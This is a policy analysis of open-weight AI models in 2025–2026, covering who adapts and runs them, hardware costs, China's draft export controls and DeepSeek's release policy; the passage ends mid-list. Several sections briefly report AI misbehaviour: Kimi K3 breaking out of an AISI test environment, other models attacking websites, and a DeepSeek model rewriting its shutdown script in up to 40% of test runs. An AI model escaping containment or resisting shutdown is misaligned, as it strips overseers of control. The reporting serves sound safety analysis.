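Open models that trail the frontier by a few months are useful only to people who can run them. In the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, some rented an open model from a hosting company, some ran or retrained one themselves, and a few trained their own from scratch.

### Companies that built on someone else's weights

In May 2025 Airbnb introduced an AI customer service agent for its American users. By October the agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. He said Airbnb did not use OpenAI's latest models much in production (Fortune, 2025). According to Airbnb, 15% fewer users now needed a human representative. An earlier Fortune article (2025) describes the 13 models as specialised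 and trained on tens of thousands of customer interactions. Airbnb was an adapter if it trained Qwen in this way, and at most an operator if it did not.

In May 2026, when a US House committee was investigating Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen, Chesky said that the company was not a customer of Alibaba and gave no data to any Chinese company (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). He told Bloomberg that Airbnb mainly used a variety of open models, some of them American. Open weights had let Airbnb use Qwen without depending on Alibaba, and it could switch to another model at any time.

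Many companies that use open models never hold the weights. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2025 that his company had moved its work from Amazon's model-hosting service to Kimi K2 because K2 performed better (The Wire China, 2025). A company can buy access to Kimi much as it would to ChatGPT, but with a choice of hosts. By July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese open-weight models (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). But OpenRouter sends its users' requests to hosts, so this ranking measures the models' popularity rather than the number of operators.

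The best-documented adapter is Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains how it made its own model:

1. It compared several open models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per word fragment.
2. It continued the original kind of training on a large collection of text, most of it code.
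3. It used reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek had for R1, on programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's own software. This step changed all the weights, unlike low-rank adaptation.

On Cursor's private test, built from its engineers' real work, Composer 2 scored 61.3, up from 36.0 for K2.5. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2. The gains on public tests were smaller. On a test of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5. On a test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7, compared with the 50.8 Moonshot had reported for K2.5. Cursor had made a model that was very good at its customers' work, and perhaps not much better than K2.5 at anything else.

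Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2. After outsiders identified Kimi as the base, Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that it accounted for only about a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Robinson had a reason to understate Kimi's contribution, but if he was right, Cursor did about three times as much training as Moonshot. Moonshot used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train the original K2 and more to turn it into K2.5, so Cursor would have used at least 9 × 10^24, about as many as Epoch estimates DeepSeek used for all of V4-Pro. Cursor may therefore have had enough computing power to train a model from scratch instead of adapting Kimi.

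It did not do so for its next version, Composer 2.5. That model also started from Kimi K2.5 and came third in an Artificial Analysis ranking of programming agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor also relied on a host. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks, an American company that rents out open models and the computers to train them.

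Other companies that adapted open-weight models changed them much less. In 2025, Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search company, each retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Cognition, one of Cursor's competitors, said only that its SWE-1.5 model started from a leading open-source model, which many outsiders took to be one of Z.ai's. Companies often don't disclose which models they start from, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

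### National projects

Governments that want a model in their own languages can also start from foreign weights. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, based earlier versions of its South-East Asian model SEA-LION on Meta's and Google's weights, and in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In Japan, the Swallow project at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the research institute AIST trained Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Japanese, English and code. This took about 16 days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips rented from Amazon. That is about 100,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4% of the 7 million Meta used for the original model.

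Other projects trained their own weights. Except for Composer 2, the table's computation estimates use the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per word fragment.

| Model | Country | Starting point | Training added | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | United States | Kimi K2.5 | Code and programming tasks | Perhaps 9 × 10^24 or more |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow | Japan | Llama 3.3 70B | About 315 billion fragments | 1.3 × 10^23 |
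| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Singapore | Qwen3-32B | Over 100 billion fragments | 2 × 10^22 |
| K2 Think | UAE | Qwen2.5-32B | Post-training for reasoning | Unknown |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | Random weights | 15 trillion fragments | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | Random weights | About 10 trillion fragments | 2 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Random weights | Unknown amount, on 3,000 H200 chips | Unknown |

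The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in the United Arab Emirates, helped to train a 65-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2024. In September 2025 the university and the company G42 released K2 Think (no relation to Kimi K2), which was based on Qwen. A second version followed in January 2026, based on a 70-billion-parameter model that the university had trained itself. The university thus moved from adapting Qwen to using its own model, but its 2024 work shows that it did not need Qwen to learn how to train one.

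In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build national models and required them to train their own weights rather than adapt a foreign model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because the part of Naver's model that processes images used weights from Qwen. SK Telecom, which had trained A.X K1 from scratch, remained in the competition.

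None of these national projects produced a model near the frontier. The Swiss universities behind Apertus used about twice as much computation as DeepSeek used for V3, but Apertus was much weaker, partly because they excluded data from websites that had opted out of AI training and partly because V3's mixture-of-experts design gets more out of the same computation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. It cites an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in which all 50 top-ranked models came from those two countries. Foreign weights gave Singapore and Japan useful models at low cost but did not make either country an independent developer near the frontier.

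### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

The largest open models are also hard to run. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

That would fill 18 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some of the weights at 16 bits, so it needs 20 accelerators, based on figures from the chip maker AMD (2026). Running the model takes further memory to keep track of each conversation. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi-K3* (2026), puts the minimum at about 1,680 gigabytes, or 21 accelerators. They usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the owner needs three servers, or 24 accelerators.

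Newer cards have more memory. AMD ran K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X cards, though it tested only whether the model's answers were correct, not how fast it ran. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Three servers of 80-gigabyte cards would cost about $420,000 a year at the $2 per card per hour that DeepSeek assumed. A large company or a university could afford that, but few individuals could.

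One running copy of a model, or instance, serves many requests at once. AMD's settings allow 64, and vLLM's allow 32 or 128 depending on the hardware. Answers come more slowly when many users share an instance. The table shows what different owners could run if every card had 80 gigabytes of memory, each instance used 24 cards and served 64 requests at once, and the owner used the cards for nothing else.

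| Owner | Cards | Instances of K3 | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with three servers | 24 | 1 | 64 |
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer | 5,448 | 227 | About 15,000 |
| A planned EU "gigafactory" | 100,000 | About 4,200 | About 270,000 |
| A large company | 240,000 | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 550,000 | About 23,000 | About 1.5 million |

The card counts for the EU's planned data centres and Colossus 2 come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The real machines could run more instances than this because their cards have more memory, but the differences between them would still be enormous.

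### Why running capacity may matter more than possession

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that reasoning models are expensive to run at their best, because they perform better when they use more computation on each question. A developer can therefore run fewer copies of a new model at first, and stolen weights are worth less to a thief without much hardware. Open weights also become both less beneficial and less dangerous, because few people can afford to run them at their best.

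Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, an attempt takes an hour, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*

The company with 240,000 cards can make 640,000 attempts in an hour, which gives it a 99.8% chance of solving the problem. Someone with three servers can make 64 attempts in that hour, which gives them a 0.06% chance, and would need about 14 months to make as many attempts as the company. The difference matters less for easier problems. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, three servers have a 99% chance of finding a solution within three days.

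Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing power, made a similar argument about China in 2025, when he was at the RAND Corporation. He expected Chinese models to match American ones, but thought the United States would keep its advantage because it had far more computing power to run them. A country's total computing power determines how many customers its companies can serve, how many agents they can run and how many experiments they can try.

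A developer can use its current model to help build the next one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims that late in K3's development, an early version did most of the team's work on speeding up its low-level chip programs. If models can take over more of this work, a developer that can run thousands of copies will improve its next model faster than one that can run only a few, even if both start with the same weights. A small operator might therefore have a near-frontier model and still never catch up with larger developers.

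The CNAS index and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) both give the United States and China about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, which leaves about a tenth for the rest of the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the US share at 75% and China's at 15%. 80,000 Hours' ratio of 16 to one would instead split that 90% into about 85% for the United States and 5% for China. The discrepancy may be partly due to timing, but the paper's data also cover only 10–20% of the world's total, and China discloses little about its newest machines.

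Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in their data in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. So even in the United States, companies own most of the hardware, rather than the government.

Ord discusses an important exception to his argument. A developer can use the extra computation during training, by having the model work through many problems and training it on the best results. The improvement is then in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it, as with DeepSeek's small R1 models. The capacity to run models therefore matters most when the gains come from letting a finished model work longer or from running more copies.

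The argument also implies that open releases can strengthen actors that already have a lot of hardware. A cloud company with hundreds of thousands of accelerators but no leading model of its own may lack only the weights, and it could run K3 on a scale that Moonshot cannot.

### When a small amount of hardware is enough

Someone without hardware can rent it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that customers of Microsoft's cloud could use K3 through Fireworks three days after Moonshot published the weights. At $2 per card per hour, renting 240,000 cards for a day would cost about $11.5 million. Many governments could afford that, but they would need to find providers with that many cards available.

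But a renter depends on the host, which can monitor use, limit it or end the contract. Moonshot also kept some control over the hosts. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Companies that run K3 inside their own products don't need this agreement.

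The cost of running a given model also tends to fall. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on SK Telecom's newer model, compares versions with eight-bit and four-bit weights. The four-bit version needs at least 370 gigabytes of memory, down from 646. Its average score on 11 tests fell only from 78.95 to 78.19, although it lost about 2.5 points on each of the two mathematics tests. Switching to four-bit weights would save less memory on K3, whose weights are mostly at four bits already. Cheaper running costs let everyone do more with a given number of cards, including the largest owners, so someone with one ten-thousandth of their hardware still has one ten-thousandth of their capacity.

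Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card performed as well as frontier models had a year or less earlier. An ordinary user is perhaps a year behind the frontier, while someone who can run the largest open models may be only a few months behind.

Cheaper models are good enough for much commercial work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that they are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Airbnb chose a cheaper model for its customer service.

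Some tasks need very little hardware. In hacking tests that AISI and CAISI ran in July 2026, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If K3's success rate is one in ten, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and a single instance could make them all at once. An attacker would then need only the weights and three servers, and would gain little from 10,000 instances. However, one success in ten is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, and defenders of a real network might notice repeated attacks.

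More hardware allows more attempts, but these help only if the model has some chance of success. In the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

Having a model matters most where a few successes are enough, as in a break-in, or where the work is routine. In competition, the capacity to run the model matters most, because a company trying to outdo its rivals in research or in serving customers needs more capacity as they add more. An actor would have to compete this way to be a pole, so downloading a model would not be enough to make it one.

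### Open weights as a hedge for states

Governments have a different reason to want open weights: a foreign government cannot cut off access to an open model as it can to a closed one. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode demonstrated a risk to countries that rely on foreign AI, which until then had been theoretical.

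They propose that governments keep copies of open models and enough hardware at home to run them, which would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than ten million. They don't recommend that most countries try to train frontier models, which they expect to cost more than a billion dollars per training run by 2027. They also propose that governments practise switching important services to the open model, so that they would still have AI, though worse, if they lost access to a closed one. They don't consider a hosted version of an open model a sufficient backup, since a government could cut off access to the host too.

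Grogan makes a stronger claim, that a government holding the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". That is true in the sense that no supplier can take the weights back, and it could be true more generally for the United States, which has most of the world's AI hardware. Most governments would still depend on others:

- **For chips.** Even the UAE, which has invested about $148 billion in AI since 2024 according to Woodward and Rogoyski, relies on American chips and has accepted American conditions, including limits on its cooperation with China.
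- **For the next model.** China could stop its companies from publishing future weights. A country that was four months behind the frontier when new releases stopped would be a year behind eight months later, if it could not improve the model itself.
- **For permission to use the model.** If the United States restricted the use of Chinese open models by its companies and allies, a country might lose access to both its main supplier and its backup through the decisions of one government.

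A country could keep using weights already on its own servers through all of these, at least until the hardware wore out. The weights would protect it well from a sudden interruption like the one in June, but offer little protection against being shut out for years.

An open backup may also discourage countries from building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. Unlike GPS, a capable open model can be downloaded, which gives a government less reason to pay for an independent developer. Open releases might therefore increase the number of operators and adapters but leave fewer independent developers than there would otherwise have been.

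### How many actors there are at each level

Nobody has counted these actors directly. The table gives rough estimates for late 2026, with separate figures for near-frontier models and for open models of any size. The independent developers in the first column of figures include those whose models are closed.

| Level | Near-frontier models | Models of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Independent developers | About 12 (range 8 to 20) | Dozens |
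| Adapters | Tens to a few hundred | Perhaps 20,000 |
| Operators | Thousands | Hundreds of thousands or more |

The estimated 12 independent developers are five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) and seven Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi). This is the most reliable figure in the table, but it depends on which companies are counted. Tencent and Xiaomi are included largely because their models are popular on OpenRouter, which is weak evidence of capability. Mistral, Nvidia, Baidu, ByteDance and Thinking Machines could arguably be added. Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a tool in 2025 for customising other developers' models, including eight versions of Qwen (The Wire China), and an open-weight model of its own in July 2026. The count would be lower if some of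 the Chinese companies could not keep up without distilling American models.

The figures for adapters are less certain. Only a few companies are publicly known to have retrained a model as large as R1 or Kimi K2.5, and the upper estimate allows for others that have not disclosed it. For models of any size, the estimate starts from the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. If the average uploader had posted ten, there would be 20,000 adapters, but ten is a guess, and the count omits companies that never publish their adapted models.

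Any estimate of the number of operators is little more than a guess based on cost. Thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could pay $420,000 a year for three servers, though many would rather use a host. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, so they must have far more operators, but download counts can't be used to estimate how many because they include automatic downloads.

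Far fewer actors could run a near-frontier model on 100,000 or more accelerators. They include some of the 12 independent developers, as well as cloud companies such as Amazon that could run Kimi K3 at that scale whether or not their own models were near the frontier. The released weights probably affect the number of poles more through these few companies than through all the smaller operators combined.

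## From open release by default to conditional release, 2026

The thousands of organisations that could run a near-frontier model depend on a few companies to publish one. At the start of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai routinely published the weights of their best models. By December, Z.ai had delayed the weights of a flagship model, Moonshot had weakened a model before release, and DeepSeek had set written conditions for publishing its own. Meta and Alibaba, which both have large businesses outside AI, had started withholding models earlier.

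### Meta and Alibaba keep some of their best models

Meta had never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg said the company would stop publishing models if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That month he also told investors that some models had become too large for most outsiders to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

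In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, without publishing its weights. In August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. By then Meta was deciding case by case, which was consistent with Zuckerberg's original reasons for openness.

Alibaba also kept its best model closed that spring. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* describes this as a first for the company, though Alibaba had already offered two of its largest 2025 models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as hosted services. Because DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of new models in April, and Z.ai did so later, Transpacifica attributed Alibaba's choice to company strategy, not government influence. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Alibaba then kept Qwen-3.7 closed but announced Qwen-3.8 as open, which would be odd if officials had told it to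 stop releasing open models.

The smaller companies were under financial pressure too. *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech* (Colville, 2026) explains that models are very expensive to build while fierce competition keeps prices low, so Chinese developers are turning to the stock market. Z.ai and MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot was raising money to qualify, possibly within six months. DeepSeek was an exception, as Liang Wenfeng gave no immediate plans to list at an investors' meeting that later leaked. Shareholders will probably want these companies to earn more from their best models, but a company that publishes a model's weights has to compete with everyone else who hosts it.

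### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day, it replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). No Chinese model had led that ranking before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

The risk consultancy AKE Group reported in July that the release had reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a model is a file, and the American government can neither stop a company in Beijing from publishing one nor recall the copies. The best chips are made in a few factories, and the United States can stop a shipment before it leaves.

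The US government could forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models. A ban would affect companies such as Fireworks, which hosts K3, and Cursor, which built on Kimi K2.5, but an operator in Brazil or Indonesia could keep using the models. It would also cost Moonshot any income from its agreements with American hosts. A developer that loses such income has less reason to publish its next model.

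Supporters of openness made their case in a joint letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The title echoes the Trump administration's 2025 action plan, which had treated open models as an American asset. But most of the strongest open models in July 2026 were Chinese, so the plan's argument could now support two opposite policies, either helping American developers publish more or keeping Chinese models out. American closed developers had a commercial interest in the second, because K3 and similar models were cheaper alternatives that their customers could run themselves.

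Distillation gave the US government another possible reason to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of sanctions over it, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Sanctions would target a company for how it had trained its model, whether or not it published the weights. The podcast's hosts also thought Washington was likely to restrict the use of Chinese open models, and said Beijing was considering whether to restrict their export.

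Lawfare expected the two governments, each for its own reasons, to end what it called the "golden age" of frequent and highly capable open releases. One reason it gave was that people can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which it doubted the Chinese government would tolerate for long.

### Openness and control in Beijing

The day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that this was one line in a speech with four themes. The first was openness and shared benefit, and the second was awareness of risk, under which Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers nonetheless concluded that China had settled the question in favour of open weights.

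China had diplomatic reasons to praise openness at that event. Twenty-nine countries signed up there as founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which is supposed to narrow the AI gap between rich and developing countries. Free models are an attractive offer to those countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that China benefits when its technical standards spread with its models. It also says Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", under which the rules for a model would depend on its risk.

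Reuters reported that summer, citing three people familiar with the talks, that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The participants had not settled the scope of the restrictions, and Transpacifica notes that any limits might apply only to future models.

It was unclear what worried the officials. In Stanford's DigiChina forum on Xi's speech, one contributor could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from fear of losing control of AI or from fear that foreigners would obtain Chinese know-how. If officials fear dangerous models, they can let developers publish models that pass safety tests. But if they fear losing know-how, a safe model is as much of a problem as a dangerous one if it is capable enough.

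Liang had gone further than Xi, reportedly pledging that DeepSeek would open even its strongest models. That matched what the company did at the time. In a document on how it trains its models, DeepSeek said that it publicly releases "all model weights" under the MIT licence. As the founder of a company with no immediate plans to go public, Liang was better placed than most to keep such a promise. But he could not keep it against the wishes of the Chinese government, and he soon made it conditional.

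### Misuse reports and a delayed release

When OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 in 2019, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By the second half of 2026, there was evidence of misuse for hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The finding shows that attackers use open models, but not how much the models helped them, since some might have managed with other tools.

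Kimi K3 also acted on its own to break out of a test environment run by the British government's AISI. Unlike some American models that summer, it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. But AISI had built the environment to contain such models, and most people who download K3 will run it with less care.

Z.ai responded to the risk by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights until August. It first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws it had found in their systems. Z.ai gave defenders the full model first, unlike OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions. If a model is good at finding flaws, early access can give defenders time to fix them before attackers can use it to search for the same ones. This helps only with flaws that someone finds and fixes before the weights are published.

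Foreign defenders may benefit less from delayed weight releases in future. A foreign company gains nothing from the delay if it learns of a flaw only after the weights are public. Z.ai published a list of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which by the company's own account included only flaws that were already public. It later took the list down and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Chinese rules dictate how companies disclose such flaws.

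### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban some exports altogether, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for uses such as national defence, according to the Associated Press.

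Other large models would need an export licence if they passed any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them in detail and lists the Chinese models that Epoch AI's data put above each in October:

| Threshold | Chinese models above it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | None (the largest had used about 2 × 10^25) |
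| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Ernie 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's top ten on performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Depends on the ranking |

The threshold for computation is the same figure that President Biden's executive order on AI used in 2023, and Chinese developers are unlikely to reach it soon. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that 95 billion of its parameters are active for each word fragment. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per fragment, training it with 10^26 operations would take:

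10^26 / (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 fragments

That is 175 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The parameter threshold is much easier to exceed, because a mixture-of-experts model can have many parameters without needing much computation. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

ChinaTalk considers the third threshold the most open to interpretation. The draft does not name a ranking body, rankings often differ, and a model would qualify by placing in the top ten on a single measure. If the ministry accepted OpenRouter's figures for usage volume, the five Chinese models that led them in July would all have qualified, even those well behind the frontier.

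A company with such a model would need a licence to export the weights. It would also need one to export what open-weight developers usually keep private, such as source code, intermediate versions of the model and methods for making training more efficient. Most of the published debate concerns the weights, but a foreign partner would need the training methods to become an independent developer.

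The effect on open releases depends on what counts as an export and how easily the ministry grants a licence:

- **Hosted access.** Chinese companies could go on serving foreign users through apps, websites and APIs without a licence, as Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).
- **Servers abroad.** Deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export. A company using its own servers there could qualify for an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).
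- **Weights already published.** A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said that the controls would not cover technology that is already public.
- **Open-source development.** The spokesperson also promised automatic licensing here, which would let an export go ahead once the company had registered it.

If the ministry treats the publication of any open-weight model as open-source development, the rules would add little more than a form to fill in. If it applies the promise narrowly, it could block a release by refusing a licence. Even under the lenient reading, the government would learn of a release in advance, which it can't count on now.

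Companies can also respond in ways that the ministry may not want. ChinaTalk notes that they have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final, since already published models are exempt. They could design models just under 2 trillion parameters, or offer their best models only through an API, which requires no licence. The draft therefore gives companies a new reason to keep a model closed if they are undecided about publishing it.

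Part of the proposal took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, a requirement that ChinaTalk could not find in any earlier revision. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. If so, before deciding what to license, the government would learn how often companies publish weights. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

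Most specialists did not expect the rules to end open releases. The safety organisation Concordia AI (2026) headed its briefing on the controls "not the end of open weight". Catherine Thorbecke took a similar view in a column titled *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, but thought Beijing was making clear that it could stop the releases. That is an important change for a country that relies on Chinese weights as a backup. Before October, such a country could assume that a Chinese company would decide whether to publish its next model. Under the draft, the company would also need the government's agreement.

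### A closed Qwen and weaker hackers

By mid-November Alibaba had released the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights. It still published the weights of smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. The name indicates 35 billion parameters, about one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3 has. At four bits per weight, a model that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Most people who adapt Qwen use small models, so they lose little for now. Companies that would have run or retrained the flagship themselves lose the most.

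Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed some of these capabilities from Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event that month that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be enough to do real harm.

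A developer can try to reduce such abilities by leaving certain material out of the training data. Unlike a filter on a website, this affects everyone who downloads the weights. But it seems to have had a limited effect on Moonshot's model. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking data, and that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. One possible reason is that finding flaws in programs takes much the same skills as writing and repairing programs, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at programming. Someone adapting the model could also train it further on the kind of data Moonshot left out.

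These decisions came soon after the draft controls, and early in November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. But government pressure may not explain all of the decisions, because Alibaba had kept flagship models closed before anyone proposed the controls and had commercial reasons to do so again. Moonshot and Tencent had less to gain commercially from making their models worse at something, so their changes are better evidence of concern about misuse or about the government's reaction to it.

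The Chinese state had not turned against openness either. Open source was a main theme of the World Internet Conference, which the country's internet regulator co-hosts, in Wuzhen from 2 to 5 November. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that China was trying to balance selling its AI abroad with keeping strategic control of it.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

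On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning severe and widespread harm from very capable models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first of this kind written specifically for open weights. In the summary, DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights because they help research and the economy and let outsiders inspect its models. It adds that the decision is usually about which channel and conditions to use for a release, and rarely about whether to release a model at all.

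The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological dangers
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves without human direction

In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. The result puts the model at one of three levels. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises them in terms close to those of the Chinese document:

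| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, testing without service safeguards, explicit approval, and consideration of a phased release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that shows, in an internal record, a sufficient margin of safety |

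A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis assesses the margin of safety, which is how far the model remains from that level after DeepSeek has done what it can to reduce the risk. DeepSeek takes its categories of red lines partly from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published together.

Suppose a new DeepSeek model is better at hacking than every open model but not as good as the best closed ones, and weaker than the best open model in the other three areas. It would be L2 for hacking and L1 for the rest, so DeepSeek would have to meet the L2 conditions before publishing it. If it equalled the best closed models at persuasion, it would be L3 in that area and need a documented margin. It could be mediocre in general rankings and still face the strictest conditions, because DeepSeek judges each area separately.

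The lowest level follows the idea of marginal risk that NTIA used in 2024. If people can already download a model that is better at hacking, releasing a weaker one adds little danger. A model's level therefore depends on what other companies have published, which matters more as all of them improve.

DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately because it keeps control of the hosted version after release but not of downloaded copies. A model may therefore appear on its website and API while the weights stay private.

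For the same reason, DeepSeek tests candidates for open release with the safeguards of its own service switched off. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia AI, about a week before the policy came out, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would have understated the rate for people who download the weights by more than a factor of three.

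DeepSeek's AI ethics committee must approve any open release at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, who may include people from outside the company, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate safety from those who manage releases. Release decisions are supposed to weigh benefits, including defenders' use of open models, as well as risks. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 for defense in July.

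If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it doesn't have to abandon an open release. According to Inc. Russia, it can wait, publish a different version, or limit some of the model's abilities. The last option would resemble what Tencent and Moonshot had done a month earlier.

News headlines made the policy sound more restrictive than it is. DeepSeek left itself free in several ways:

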